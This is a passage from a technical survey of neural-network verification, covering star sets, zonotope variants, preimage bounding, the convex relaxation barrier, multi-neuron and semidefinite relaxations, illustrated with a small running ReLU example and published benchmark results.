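Applying a layer's weights changes c and V but not the inequalities, and each new constraint on the set adds a row to C and d. A zonotope is the special case where the only constraints are −1 ≤ αi ≤ 1.

Star sets can represent a ReLU layer exactly if the verifier splits them. For each unstable neuron, the verifier makes one copy of the set with the constraint z ≥ 0, where h = z, and another with z ≤ 0, where h = 0. This works at any depth because, as Liu and colleagues explain, a ReLU layer turns a union of polytopes into another union of polytopes. The running example ends with four star sets, one for each row of the table in the first section, and their combined range is exactly [0, 2]. With n unstable neurons, there can be up to 2ⁿ sets.

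*Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (Tran, Bak and colleagues, 2020) also gives a version that doesn't split. It adds one new variable and the three inequalities of the triangle relaxation for each unstable neuron. The running example then has the range [0, 3], the same as in the linear program. The method extends to max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small block of an image. Suppose a block's largest value is either 4 + α or 3, with α between −2 and 2. The exact method splits the set at α = −1, while the approximate one adds a variable β with β ≥ 4 + α, β ≥ 3 and β ≤ 6.

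Finding a neuron's range now requires solving linear programs, whereas with a zonotope it takes only a sum. Tran and colleagues estimate that, at 0.01 seconds per program, finding every range in a layer of 224 × 224 × 32 values would take about 10 hours. They therefore compute rough ranges first and solve linear programs only for the neurons that might be unstable.

The star method's developers compared its approximate version with zonotopes and DeepPoly on MNIST images in which about 25 bright pixels were darkened, each to an unknown value of up to 1.5 per cent of its original value. On a medium-sized network, the star method proved robustness for 88 of 100 images and DeepPoly for 38. The zonotope method proved none in any of the tests, and in one example it took 93 seconds, compared with 0.74 seconds for the star method. The developers used their own implementations of zonotopes and DeepPoly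 in NNV, the tool that also includes the star method, so the results, especially the timings, may not hold for other implementations.

They also analysed VGG16 and VGG19, two large image classifiers, but on tiny input sets. Each set was a segment of the line between an image and an adversarial version of it, at most 0.0000002 times as long as the distance between the two. In one case, the approximate method was inconclusive on VGG19, while the exact method found an image of a bell pepper that the network classified as a strawberry. In another, both methods proved robustness, but splitting raised the time from 197 to 1,770 seconds. Tran and colleagues conclude that the size of the input set affects performance more than anything else, and that all methods, including theirs, can handle large networks only when the input set is small.

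Two current tools, nnenum from Stony Brook University and NNV from Vanderbilt University, build on star sets and combine them with shapes that take less computation, according to their teams' descriptions in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. nnenum also uses zonotopes and single linear bounds, while NNV starts with its loosest approximation and uses exact analysis only if its approximations fail. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) explains that NNV's relaxed star set contains the approximate one, which contains the exact set. A parameter β controls the relaxation, and at β = 0 the relaxed and approximate sets are the same.

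### Zonotopes with constraints, switches and curves

PyRAT adds inequalities on the error terms to make a constrained zonotope. For each unstable neuron, it keeps the parallelogram but also requires h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, which cuts the parallelogram down to the triangle. PyRAT adjusts the multipliers of the dual problem by gradient ascent instead of calling a solver. Any nonnegative multipliers give a valid bound, so PyRAT can stop early, like α-CROWN.

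A hybrid zonotope also has binary error terms, which can only be −1 or 1. They switch between the two pieces of a ReLU, so the shape can represent a ReLU network exactly. A layer with d neurons adds 4d continuous terms, d binary terms and 3d constraints, so the description grows only linearly with the number of neurons. Computing the range of an output is difficult, because the verifier must solve a mixed-integer program over all the binary terms. Lemesle and colleagues say that the approach currently scales only to small networks.

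Polynomial zonotopes allow products and powers of the error terms, such as e1² or e1·e2, so their boundaries can curve and they need not be convex. Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, approximate each unstable ReLU with a quadratic function. One of their formulas makes the curve meet the ReLU at both ends of the interval and have zero slope at the lower end. On [−2, 2] it gives (z + 2)²/8, which is never below the ReLU and at most 1/2 above it. The slack is therefore half of that in the ordinary zonotope. Substituting z1 and z2 gives

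y = 1/2 + e1 + (e1² + e2²)/4 + (e3 + e4)/4.

The squares lie between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2.5. None of the linear relaxations so far gave an upper bound below 3. The simple range formula that Kochdumper and colleagues use treats e1 and e1² as unrelated, and gives the range as [−1, 2.5]. Finding the exact range of a polynomial zonotope would take too much computation to repeat for every neuron.

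The number of terms grows quickly because squaring an expression multiplies every pair of terms in it. If nothing merges or cancels, two terms become 5 after one layer, then 20, 230 and 26,795. Kochdumper and colleagues therefore recommend reducing the order after each layer of a deep network or switching to linear approximations. For the ACAS Xu networks, they used quadratics in the first two layers and straight lines in the rest. Zhang, Huang and colleagues apply a constrained version to transformers in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026). They keep the k largest product terms and enclose the others in a box. With k = 0 their method reduces to interval arithmetic, and they found that k = 16 was enough for nearly exact results.

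| Shape | Weights and constants | Effect of each unstable ReLU | Range of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | needs a new box | none on size | [0, 4] |
| Zonotope | exact | adds an error term | [−1, 3] |
| Polynomial zonotope (quadratic) | exact | multiplies terms in pairs, adds an error term | [−1, 2.5] |
| Star set, no splitting | exact | adds a variable and three inequalities | [0, 3] |
| Star set, splitting | exact | can double the number of sets | [0, 2] |

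### Geometric and functional loss

The zonotope and the best linear relaxation (α-CROWN) both prove only y ≤ 3, but for different reasons. α-CROWN uses a box that is larger than the true set of pre-activations, which Chiu and colleagues call geometric loss. The zonotope uses linear bounds that are weaker than its shape allows, which they call functional loss.

Before the ReLUs, the zonotope contains exactly the diamond, but it then bounds each neuron using only the interval [−2, 2], which throws away the diamond's shape. A verifier that used the whole diamond could prove

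y ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + 1 = x1 + 1 ≤ 2.

This bound has the same slopes as the sum of the two chords but a constant of 1 instead of 2. It holds at the diamond's four corners, and therefore throughout the diamond, because y is a convex function of z1 and z2. It fails at the point (2, 2), where it gives 3 but the ReLUs add up to 4, so a method that must cover the whole box can't use it.

A box fits especially loosely when the allowed inputs form an ℓ2 ball. The smallest box around a ball in n dimensions has corners √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. For a 784-pixel MNIST image, that factor is 28. An ellipsoid, which is a stretched and rotated ball, would fit exactly. Multiplying an ellipsoid by a weight matrix produces another ellipsoid, but a ReLU layer turns it into a different kind of shape, so the verifier must find a new enclosure.

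General ellipsoids also take a lot of storage, since one over 1,000 neurons needs a matrix with a million entries. An ellipsoid whose axes line up with the coordinates needs only 2,000 numbers, but most weight matrices rotate it out of alignment. For example, if a thin ellipse with half-lengths of 1 and 0.1 is tilted at 45 degrees, the smallest ellipse around it with horizontal and vertical axes is a circle of radius 1, which is ten times too wide in the narrow direction. Chiu and colleagues show that, in general, this factor is the ratio between the largest and smallest stretch of the suitably scaled weight matrix.

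### How errors build up

A layer's weights can magnify errors from the previous layer, and a range that is too wide can make a stable neuron look unstable. This second effect occurs in DeepPoly's two-layer example, where a plain zonotope gives z3 the range [−1, 3] and so adds an error term for a neuron that is actually stable. The property holds if the margin s − t is always positive. The true minimum margin is 1, but after two layers the zonotope proves only s − t ≥ 0.25, which is still enough to verify the property.

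The problem is worse in a feedback loop, where a network steers a physical system and its errors return as inputs. Kochdumper and colleagues analyse such a system one control cycle at a time. They compute the controller's possible outputs for the current set of states, combine the two sets, and work out which states the system can reach before the next decision. Those states are the starting set for the next cycle.

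For example, suppose a controller computes u = −ReLU(x)/2 + ReLU(−x)/2, which equals −x/2, and the next state is x + u. Each cycle halves the state, so a state that starts in [−1, 1] is within 0.001 of zero after ten cycles. Interval arithmetic doesn't track that u always opposes x, so its interval grows by half each cycle and reaches ±58, which could make this stable system look unstable. A zonotope preserves the relationship between x and u through a shared error term. It shrinks by a quarter each cycle and reaches ±0.056, but by then it has 21 error terms.

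Splitting would remove the error in this example, but the number of sets then tends to grow over time. Kochdumper and colleagues note that early exact methods had to merge their sets into convex hulls or boxes, which often reintroduced large over-approximations. Their polynomial zonotopes instead use the same error terms for the state and the controller's output, which helped them verify most of their feedback benchmarks faster than earlier tools. For physical systems with linear dynamics, *NNV* (2020) reports that star sets can eliminate the rapid growth in over-approximation seen with its polyhedron method.

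### From outputs back to inputs

The methods so far bound the outputs that come from given inputs. The reverse problem is to bound the preimage, the set of inputs that lead to given outputs. For example, an engineer might want to find the positions from which a controller will steer a robot into an obstacle.

Computing the exact preimage is intractable for large networks, but linear bounds can give a larger set that contains it and a smaller set inside it. If a verifier has shown that L(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ U(x) for linear functions L and U, then every input with f(x) ≥ 1.5 satisfies U(x) ≥ 1.5, and every input with L(x) ≥ 1.5 satisfies f(x) ≥ 1.5. In the running example, the bounds are 2·x1 ≤ y ≤ x1 + 2. All inputs with y ≥ 1.5 therefore have x1 ≥ −0.5, a region that covers 75 per cent of the square. All inputs with x1 ≥ 0.75, which make up 12.5 per cent of the square, have y ≥ 1.5. The exact preimage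 covers 14.1 per cent.

The outer bound is loose because the limits on z1 and z2 come from the whole square. Kotha, Brix and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages*, tighten it with INVPROP, which also uses the condition on the output to narrow the limits on earlier neurons. In the running example, knowing that x1 ≥ −0.5 raises the lower limits on z1 and z2 from −2 to −1.5. The chords become tighter, and the same calculation now gives x1 ≥ −0.19. The next round gives x1 ≥ 0.01, and with further rounds the bound approaches 1/3. The leftmost input that leads to y ≥ 1.5 has x1 = 0.5.

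Kotha and colleagues tested INVPROP on a standard control problem to find which states would reach an obstacle. Over ten time steps, this repeated tightening reduced the volume of the enclosure by four orders of magnitude. In some settings, their enclosures were over 2,500 times tighter than those of earlier work. The same idea helps with ordinary robustness proofs. The verifier adds the constraint that the classification is wrong and bounds the inputs that could satisfy it. If none are left, the network is robust. INVPROP is now part of α,β-CROWN. CORA also encloses the set of unsafe inputs and shrinks the enclosure step by step.

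*PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) computes both outer and inner approximations as unions of non-overlapping polytopes. Its algorithm repeatedly splits the inputs, either along a coordinate or by the sign of a neuron's pre-activation, and recomputes the linear bounds on each part. Splitting on both neurons in the running example would recover the full 14.1 per cent.

An inner approximation can support a guarantee about how much of the input set meets a specification. If the specification is y < 1.5, an ordinary verifier finds a counterexample and stops. Preimage bounds also show, before any splitting, that between 12.5 and 33.3 per cent of the input set fails. PREMAP can therefore prove statements such as "the network chooses the right parking space for at least 90 per cent of positions in this area". This may be useful for an imperfect network, but it allows failures in the other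 10 per cent, and real inputs may be concentrated there. It is a poor guarantee against an attacker, who will choose inputs that fail.

*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) partly addresses this with PREMAP2, which can weight inputs by how likely they are. PREMAP2 also extends the method to convolutional networks and to patch attacks, where an attacker controls every pixel in a small part of an image. It ran at least ten times faster than PREMAP on control tasks and finished about three times as many of the non-trivial patch problems within the time limit. Every input in its inner approximation provably meets the condition, but PREMAP2 estimates the approximation's volume by sampling and can give a confidence interval for the estimate.

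Measuring a preimage is probably harder than deciding whether a violation exists. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* that the problem is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a 3-SAT problem. Their method, RF-ProVe, gives up certainty to scale better. Randomised decision trees propose regions of inputs, which the method then refines by sampling. With high confidence, all but a small share of the inputs in each region meet the output condition.

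## Why do neuron-by-neuron relaxations stay loose, and what do joint constraints add?

The linear program gives an upper limit of 3 for the running example, even though its constraints on each ReLU are as tight as convex constraints on that neuron's input and output can be. More solver time or better slopes won't lower this limit. By 2019 researchers had published at least half a dozen verifiers that relax one neuron at a time, each somewhat tighter or faster than the last, and nobody knew how much further this approach could go.

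### The barrier experiment of 2019

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) begins by putting these verifiers into one framework. The exact problem contains an equation h = σ(z) for every neuron, where σ is the activation function. A layer-wise relaxation replaces each equation with two inequalities, which bound h below by a convex function of z and above by a concave one for all z in [l, u]. Fast-Lin, CROWN, DeepPoly and the zonotope method all use a straight line for each bound and differ only in which lines they choose. The tightest relaxation uses the highest convex function below σ and the lowest concave function above it, which for ReLU gives the triangle.

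Some verifiers worked with dual problems instead, but Salman and colleagues proved that this can't give a tighter bound. The dual of the relaxed problem has the same optimum as the relaxed problem. So does the Lagrangian dual of the exact, non-convex problem, even though it is formulated without the triangle. This dual assigns a multiplier to each equation, which splits the network into separate small problems, one per neuron. Each minimises a linear function of z and h over the graph of σ. A linear function has the same minimum over a set as over its convex hull (the smallest convex set that contains it), so replacing the graph with the triangle doesn't change the minimum. The proof covers ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and max pooling with non-overlapping windows, among others.

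All these methods therefore share one limit, which Salman and colleagues set out to measure. They solved two LPs for every hidden neuron to get the tightest possible bounds l and u, and then one more for each wrong class. This took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 CPU nodes. They compared the results with Wong and Kolter's fast dual bound, a PGD attack, and an exact mixed-integer solver with a one-hour time limit.

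The table shows some of their robust error results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Robust error is the percentage of test images that the network misclassifies, either unchanged or after some change of at most ε per pixel. The attack gives a lower bound on robust error, and the verifiers give upper bounds. Where the exact solver ran out of time, the table shows a range.

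| Training | ε | PGD attack | Exact solver | Best LP | Wong and Kolter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.1 | 10.2–13.5 | 26.4 | 35.1 |
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.4 | 20.4–48.7 | 65.7 | 75.9 |
| On PGD attacks | 0.1 | 15.9 | 16.3–34.4 | 61.6 | 71.3 |
| On Wong and Kolter's bound | 0.1 | 13.4 | 14.5 | 17.2 | 18.3 |

In the third row, attacks can succeed on at most 34.4 per cent of the images, but the best LP fails to certify 61.6 per cent. So at least 27 per cent of the test images are robust, but no layer-wise relaxation can prove it. In every row of the table, solving the LP exactly removed less than half of the excess in Wong and Kolter's bound.

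A second experiment estimated the largest safe radius for ten images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the radius that the relaxations certified was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the smallest adversarial change PGD found, for networks trained normally or adversarially. On CIFAR-10, it was 1.5 to 2 times smaller for all networks. Some of this gap may arise because PGD can miss smaller changes that also fool the network, but the exact solver's results in the table show that much of it comes from the relaxation.

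Salman and colleagues concluded that the whole class of methods faces an inherent barrier, but they were less concerned about its effect on training. The last row of the table shows that a network trained on a loose bound can adapt until the bound is nearly accurate, here within about four percentage points. They named three sources of looseness: each layer's relaxation treats the pre-activations as filling a box, errors in early limits carry over into later ones, and every unstable neuron adds a little error. A method that improves on any of these might get past the barrier. Semidefinite programs are one candidate because they can represent interactions between neurons in the same layer.

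The theorem still holds, but the experiment is out of date. α-CROWN, published a year later, tunes the same kind of bounds on a GPU in a tiny fraction of the time. Its lines still lie inside the framework, so its bounds can approach those of the best LP but never beat them. The larger change is that leading verifiers no longer rely on a layer-wise relaxation alone. According to Chiu and colleagues, they now combine bound propagation with case splitting, cutting planes and constraints on groups of neurons. These additions tighten the bounds a lot at small radii but help less as the radius grows, because the number of unstable neurons rises quickly and the underlying LP gets looser.

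### Why two tight triangles make a loose pair

Every point in a convex hull is a weighted average of points in the original set. At the input (1, 0) in the running example, both pre-activations equal 1, so both ReLU outputs should be 1. The triangle also allows an output of 1.5 there, because the pre-activation and output pair (1, 1.5) is three quarters of (2, 2) plus one quarter of (−2, 0), both of which are pairs the neuron can actually produce.

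The LP reaches y = 3 by assigning 1.5 to both neurons, but each 1.5 comes from a separate average over inputs. If both had to come from the same average, z1 and z2 would each equal 2 on three quarters of the weight, so both would equal 2 on at least half of it. No input makes both equal 2, since z1 + z2 is never more than 2.

A joint relaxation makes the two neurons share one average. It takes the convex hull of all the combinations (z1, z2, h1, h2) that the network can produce. The lines z1 = 0 and z2 = 0 cut the diamond of possible pre-activations into four triangles, one for each on/off pattern. On each triangle the outputs are linear, so the hull needs only the triangles' corners: the centre of the diamond and its four tips. These five points in four dimensions give a shape with five faces:

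h1 ≥ 0
h1 ≥ z1
h2 ≥ 0
h2 ≥ z2
h1 + h2 ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + 1

The first four inequalities are the lower sides of the two triangle relaxations. The fifth, which replaces both chords, is the bound from the previous section that holds on the diamond but not on the whole box. It proves y ≤ 2.

Relaxing both neurons together gives a tighter result only if the verifier also has the diamond. Salman and colleagues show that if the verifier has only a separate interval for each pre-activation, the convex hull of the whole ReLU layer is the same as relaxing each neuron separately. Here the verifier can find the diamond by bounding z1 + z2 and z1 − z2 the way it bounds pre-activations, which gives [−2, 2] for both.

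### Joint constraints at an affordable price

The same calculation for k unstable neurons must go through up to 2ᵏ on/off patterns. A layer with 100 unstable neurons can have about 10³⁰ patterns, so nobody computes the hull of a whole layer.

k-ReLU, which Singh and colleagues introduced in 2019, was the first multi-neuron relaxation. It computes joint constraints for groups of at most k unstable neurons and adds them to the triangles. With k = 2 and the diamond, it solves the running example. A small k keeps each hull manageable, but 100 neurons contain 161,700 different groups of three, so a verifier also has to choose its groups. PRIMA, which Müller and colleagues published in 2022, saves time by approximating the hulls from outside instead of computing them exactly. PRIMA has since become a baseline for others to beat. Xu, Zhang and Du (2026), in *SART*, report that an incomplete verifier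 built on a more economical mixed-integer encoding had a higher success rate than PRIMA and took 44.6 per cent less time.

Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, found a way past the barrier that still handles one neuron at a time. The triangle is the best relaxation of h as a function of the single number z. But z is a weighted sum of many values from the previous layer, and a constraint can use those values separately. The first neuron in the running example computes h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), and it satisfies

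h1 ≤ 1 + x2.

The inequality h1 ≤ 1 + x2 holds whether the first neuron is on or off. If it is on, h1 = x1 + x2, and x1 is at most 1. If it is off, h1 = 0, and 1 + x2 is never negative. The second neuron satisfies h2 ≤ 1 − x2 for the same reason, and adding the two inequalities gives y ≤ 2. The chord for the first neuron, h1 ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1, is the average of h1 ≤ 1 + x2 and h1 ≤ 1 + x1, which is also valid. The proof needs h1 ≤ 1 + x2 itself, which the average does not imply.

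The number of these inequalities can grow exponentially with the number of inputs to a neuron, so a verifier adds only the ones that its current solution violates. On a standard collection of test networks, a fast bound-propagation method that used these inequalities outperformed the strongest algorithm subject to the barrier.

Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, return to joint constraints but generate them for only a few neurons. Their method, PMNR, first runs an ordinary single-neuron analysis. It then picks neurons using heuristics that other verifiers use to decide which neuron to split into cases. These heuristics are suitable because they already identify neurons whose relaxation is too loose. PMNR computes joint constraints for the chosen neurons, uses them to tighten the limits across the network, and can repeat the process.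 Each new set of constraints follows logically from the previous ones, so the result is sound and never looser than the initial single-neuron analysis.

Shmuel and Katz built PMNR into Marabou, a complete verifier that improves on Reluplex. With PMNR, Marabou solved 49 per cent more local robustness queries on fully connected MNIST networks and took 17 per cent less time than without it. They compared PMNR only with other bounding methods inside Marabou, so it isn't clear how it would perform against a GPU-based tool such as α,β-CROWN. Its performance on convolutional networks is also unclear.

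### Functions that single-neuron relaxations can't bound exactly

A bound might be loose because of the particular network chosen. Many ReLU networks compute the same function, and one of them could be easier to bound tightly than the rest. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, asked whether such a network always exists.

Every convex piecewise linear function of one input can be expressed by a network that the triangle relaxation and DeepPoly both bound exactly. This is not true of interval arithmetic. With multi-neuron relaxations, exact bounds are possible for every piecewise linear function of one input, convex or not, using a network with a single hidden layer.

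With two inputs, single-neuron relaxations already fail on max(x1, x2). No ReLU network that computes it gets exact bounds from the triangle relaxation on every box of inputs. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, work through the natural network,

max(x1, x2) = x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2),

with both inputs between 0 and 1. The chord gives ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 1/2, so the triangle's upper limit for the maximum is 1.5. The true limit is 1. k-ReLU gives 1.5 as well, whatever k is, because the network has only one unstable neuron and so there is nothing to group it with. Mao and colleagues therefore use a stronger relaxation, which may link a neuron's output to all the values entering its layer, including those of stable neurons. It finds that ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ 1 − x2, and so the maximum is at most 1. This is the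 same idea as the tightened inequalities of Tjandraatmadja and colleagues. By nesting the function, as in max(max(x1, x2), x3), Mao and colleagues get exact bounds for any number of inputs while treating only one neuron jointly in each layer.

### Joint constraints have a barrier too

Joint constraints on small groups of neurons help, and in networks with one hidden layer, constraints on sufficiently large groups close the gap entirely. The output is a linear function of the hidden values, and a linear function has the same extremes over a set as over its convex hull, so replacing the set with its hull does not loosen the bounds on the output.

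The argument fails with a second hidden layer, because the function that follows the first hidden layer is no longer linear. Mao and colleagues study the best possible layer-wise relaxation. It takes the convex set found for one layer's values and computes the exact convex hull of everything the next layer can produce from them, using all the neurons at once. This would take far too much computation for a large network, but no method that handles one layer at a time, including k-ReLU and PRIMA, can be tighter. They prove that even this relaxation can have arbitrarily large error.

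The proof needs only a small network with one input, x, between −1 and 1:

u1 = ReLU(x + 1)
u2 = ReLU(x)
f = 2|u1 − 1| + 2|u2 − 0.5|

Each absolute value is a sum of two ReLUs, since |a| = ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a), so computing f takes a second hidden layer. As x goes from −1 to 1, the point (u1, u2) moves in a straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 0), then in another straight line to (2, 1). On this path, f is at least 1. But the path's convex hull is a filled triangle that includes the midpoint between the path's two ends, (1, 0.5), and f = 0 at that point. Constraints on later layers can't remove the point, so the relaxation can prove at best that f ≥ 0, even though the true minimum is 1. Multiplying the output weights by 1,000 increases this error to 1,000.

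That multiplication also widens the true range of f, so the error may be large only in absolute terms. Mao and colleagues give a separate construction in which the proven range can be any number of times wider than the true one.

A cross-layer relaxation computes the hull of several consecutive layers together. It is exact if it covers the whole network, but computing it then amounts to solving the original problem. Mao and colleagues show that covering any fixed share of the layers below 100 per cent can still leave the relaxation inexact. They take the same counterexample and insert layers between its two halves that pass their values on unchanged. With enough of these, no group of consecutive layers within the allowed share can reach from one half to the other, and the relaxation again fails to exclude the false point (1, 0.5). For a share of 99 per cent, their formula pads the network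 from five layers to 600, counting linear and ReLU steps as separate layers. The result, which they call a universal convex barrier, also holds for sigmoid and tanh networks. They formalised the proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step.

The theorems show that for any fixed relaxation of this kind, any input polytope with more than one point, and any size of error, there is some network on which the relaxation has an error that large. Networks trained in practice don't have 595 idle layers in the middle. How much precision is lost on ordinary networks remains an empirical question, like the one Salman and colleagues investigated for single-neuron methods.

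### What the theorems leave open

Mao and colleagues prove that any ReLU network can be rewritten so that it computes the same outputs on a given input set and its best layer-wise relaxation is exact there. They append a few neurons that clip the output to its true range, which changes nothing on the allowed inputs but keeps the relaxation within that range. They acknowledge that the construction isn't practical, because it needs the exact bounds in advance.

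They also describe this as something no single-neuron relaxation can achieve, which needs a qualification. Take the running example and add one more neuron:

y′ = 2 − ReLU(2 − y)

Interval arithmetic, the crudest method available, puts y in [0, 4], so 2 − y is in [−2, 2], its ReLU is in [0, 2], and y′ is in [0, 2], which is exact. The argument is circular, however, since y′ equals y only if y ≤ 2, which is what we wanted to prove. So on one fixed input set, clipping works without any joint constraints. Joint constraints help when a single network must get exact bounds on every input box, which is how the impossibility result for the maximum has to be read. With them, the network x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2) gets exact bounds on any box.

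The more useful remedy is to divide the input set. The best layer-wise relaxation is exact on any piece whose image stays convex at every layer. In the counterexample, cutting the input at x = 0 separates the two straight parts of the path. Each part is convex, so taking its hull adds no points, and the bound on each half is exactly 1.

Verifiers that split on neurons already divide the problem in this way, and Mao and colleagues show that the joint relaxation never needs more pieces in the worst case than a single-neuron one, and sometimes needs far fewer. To get exact bounds for the maximum of d inputs, a verifier that uses DeepPoly has to go through 2^(d−1) cases (1,024 when d is 11), while the joint relaxation needs no splitting.

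The comparison assumes that the single-neuron verifier keeps splitting until every neuron is stable. Real verifiers stop once a bound proves the property, which is often much earlier. The count also leaves out the time spent on each piece, which is longer with joint constraints. One compromise is to compute the joint constraints once, before splitting. Mao and colleagues cite 2022 work by Ferrari and colleagues, who found that this gave better overall performance.

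## What do semidefinite and other conic programs gain, and at what cost?

The computation needed for joint constraints on groups of neurons grows quickly with group size. A semidefinite program (SDP) instead relates neurons through their pairwise products. A network with n neurons has only about n²/2 of these products, so an SDP can include them all, with no need to choose groups.

### Writing a ReLU with products

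Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, start from three conditions that all hold exactly when h = ReLU(z):

h ≥ 0
h ≥ z
h(h − z) = 0

The third condition makes h equal to either 0 or z, and the first two require it to be the larger. The limits −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 on an input become x² ≤ 1. The problem is now linear except for some products of two variables.

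Let v = (1, x1, x2, h1, h2) list the constant 1 and the running example's variables. The 5 × 5 matrix X = vvᵀ then contains the product of every pair of entries in v. Replacing each product in the conditions with the matching entry of X makes the conditions linear. For example, h1(h1 − x1 − x2) = 0 becomes the requirement that the entry for h1² equal the sum of the entries for h1·x1 and h1·x2.

The difficulty now is the requirement that X = vvᵀ for a single list v. This means that X has rank one, and rank-one matrices don't form a convex set. The relaxation replaces this requirement with a weaker one, that X have no negative eigenvalues, which is true of every matrix of the form vvᵀ. The result is an SDP whose maximum is an upper bound on y.

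### The running example on the square

A matrix with no negative eigenvalues is a table of dot products between vectors. The SDP therefore treats each quantity as a vector instead of a number. A vector e of length 1 stands for the constant 1, and the relaxed value of any quantity is the dot product of its vector with e. If every vector is a multiple of e, the vectors behave like ordinary numbers and the relaxation is exact.

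The condition h(h − z) = 0 now makes the vector h perpendicular to h − z, which places the tip of h on a sphere that has z as a diameter. The point of this sphere farthest along e gives the largest possible value of h:

(value of z + length of z)/2

For ordinary numbers, this is the formula ReLU(z) = (z + |z|)/2. The relaxation is loose to the extent that a vector's length exceeds the size of its value.

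Adding the two neurons gives

y ≤ x1 + (length of z1 + length of z2)/2.

Since z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2, the squared lengths of z1 and z2 add up to twice the sum of the squared lengths of x1 and x2, so they total at most 4. Two lengths whose squares total at most 4 have a sum of at most 2√2. So y ≤ 1 + √2, or about 2.41, and the SDP's optimum equals this bound. The linear program gave 3, and the true maximum is 2.

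The improvement comes from bounding the lengths of z1 and z2 together. In the linear program, each neuron can take the value 1.5 at the input (1, 0) regardless of the other's value. For a single neuron, the SDP is no better than the triangle relaxation and often slightly worse. If z lies between −1 and 3, for instance, the SDP allows h up to 0.87 at z = 0, while the triangle allows up to 0.75. A verifier can add the triangle's inequalities to the SDP to get the benefit of both.

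The SDP's advantage over the linear program grows with the size of the network. Raghunathan and colleagues bound the sum of the outputs of a layer with d inputs, m neurons and random weights of +1 or −1. The linear program's bound is at least md/2, while the SDP's is, with high probability, at most a constant times m√d + d√m. When m and d are equal, the SDP's bound is tighter by a factor that grows like √d.

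### How tight and how slow is the full SDP?

For deeper networks, the SDP repeats the ReLU conditions for every layer and adds limits on the hidden values, which Raghunathan and colleagues computed with interval arithmetic. Without these limits, the SDP failed to certify more than 90 per cent of the images.

They tested it on 1,000 MNIST images at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. The first two networks in the table have one hidden layer of 500 neurons, and the third has hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50.

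| Training method | Errors under PGD attack | Not certified by SDP | Not certified by LP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound on the network's gradient | 15% | 20% | 97% |
| LP bound | 18% | 20% | 22% |
| PGD attacks | 9% | 18% | 100% |

The LP was useful only on the network trained to suit it, whereas the SDP worked on all three, though none had been trained with this SDP. Both methods used limits from interval arithmetic, and tighter limits would probably have improved the LP's score on the third network. Some of the images that the SDP failed to certify may really be vulnerable. After a PGD attack, the correct class led by an average margin of 1.2 on these images, against 4.5 on the certified ones.

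The SDP took about 25 minutes per image and the LP about 5. With 784 inputs and 500 hidden neurons, the matrix X has 1,285 rows and about 826,000 distinct entries. General solvers use interior-point methods, which repeatedly solve large systems of equations. Their running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of neurons, so doubling the network's size makes each step about eight times slower.

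In 2020, Dathathri and colleagues published an SDP method that uses hardware acceleration and less memory than earlier ones. Even with such advances, Chiu and colleagues describe SDPs as computationally prohibitive for networks with more than 10,000 neurons. They add that an SDP for a deep network needs tight limits on each hidden neuron to work well, but the SDP is too slow to compute these limits, so they have to come from a looser method.

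### The running example on a disc

SDPs are especially useful when the allowed inputs form an ℓ2 ball, which limits the total size of a change. For an MNIST image with brightness scaled from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 radius of 0.25 allows one pixel to change by 0.25, or all 784 pixels to change by about 0.009 each.

Suppose the running example's inputs lie in the disc x1² + x2² ≤ 1 instead of the square. The true maximum of y is still 2, at (1, 0). The pre-activations satisfy

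z1² + z2² = 2(x1² + x2²) ≤ 2,

and they fill a disc of radius √2.

Ordinary bound propagation encloses this disc in a box, where each pre-activation lies between −√2 and √2. The chord for each neuron is h ≤ z/2 + √2/2, and adding the two chords gives

y ≤ x1 + √2 ≤ 2.41.

With the disc itself, we can use ReLU(z) = (z + |z|)/2 to write

y = x1 + (|z1| + |z2|)/2.

On a disc of radius √2, |z1| + |z2| is at most 2, so

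y ≤ x1 + 1 ≤ 2.

The two bounds have the same slope and differ only in the constant. The box gives a larger constant because it includes the corner (√2, √2), which is outside the disc.

Suppose the pre-activations of n neurons fill a ball of radius ρ around zero. For the sum of the outputs, the chords' constants add up to nρ/2. Using the ball instead gives a constant of √n·ρ/2, which is √n times smaller, or ten times smaller for 100 neurons. This is the largest possible gain, and it occurs only when all the neurons matter equally. If the output depends on only one neuron, there is no gain.

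### SDP-CROWN adds one number per layer

*SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) brings this improvement to large networks. It takes its slopes from α-CROWN and uses an SDP only to find a better constant for each layer. This SDP can be worked out on paper, leaving a formula with one adjustable number λ per layer, whereas a full SDP has about n² unknowns for a layer of n neurons.

The formula for the running example comes from an elementary inequality. For any λ > 0,

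|z| ≤ λz² + 1/(4λ),

because the right side minus the left is a perfect square. Applying it to both neurons and using z1² + z2² ≤ 2 gives

y ≤ x1 + λ + 1/(4λ).

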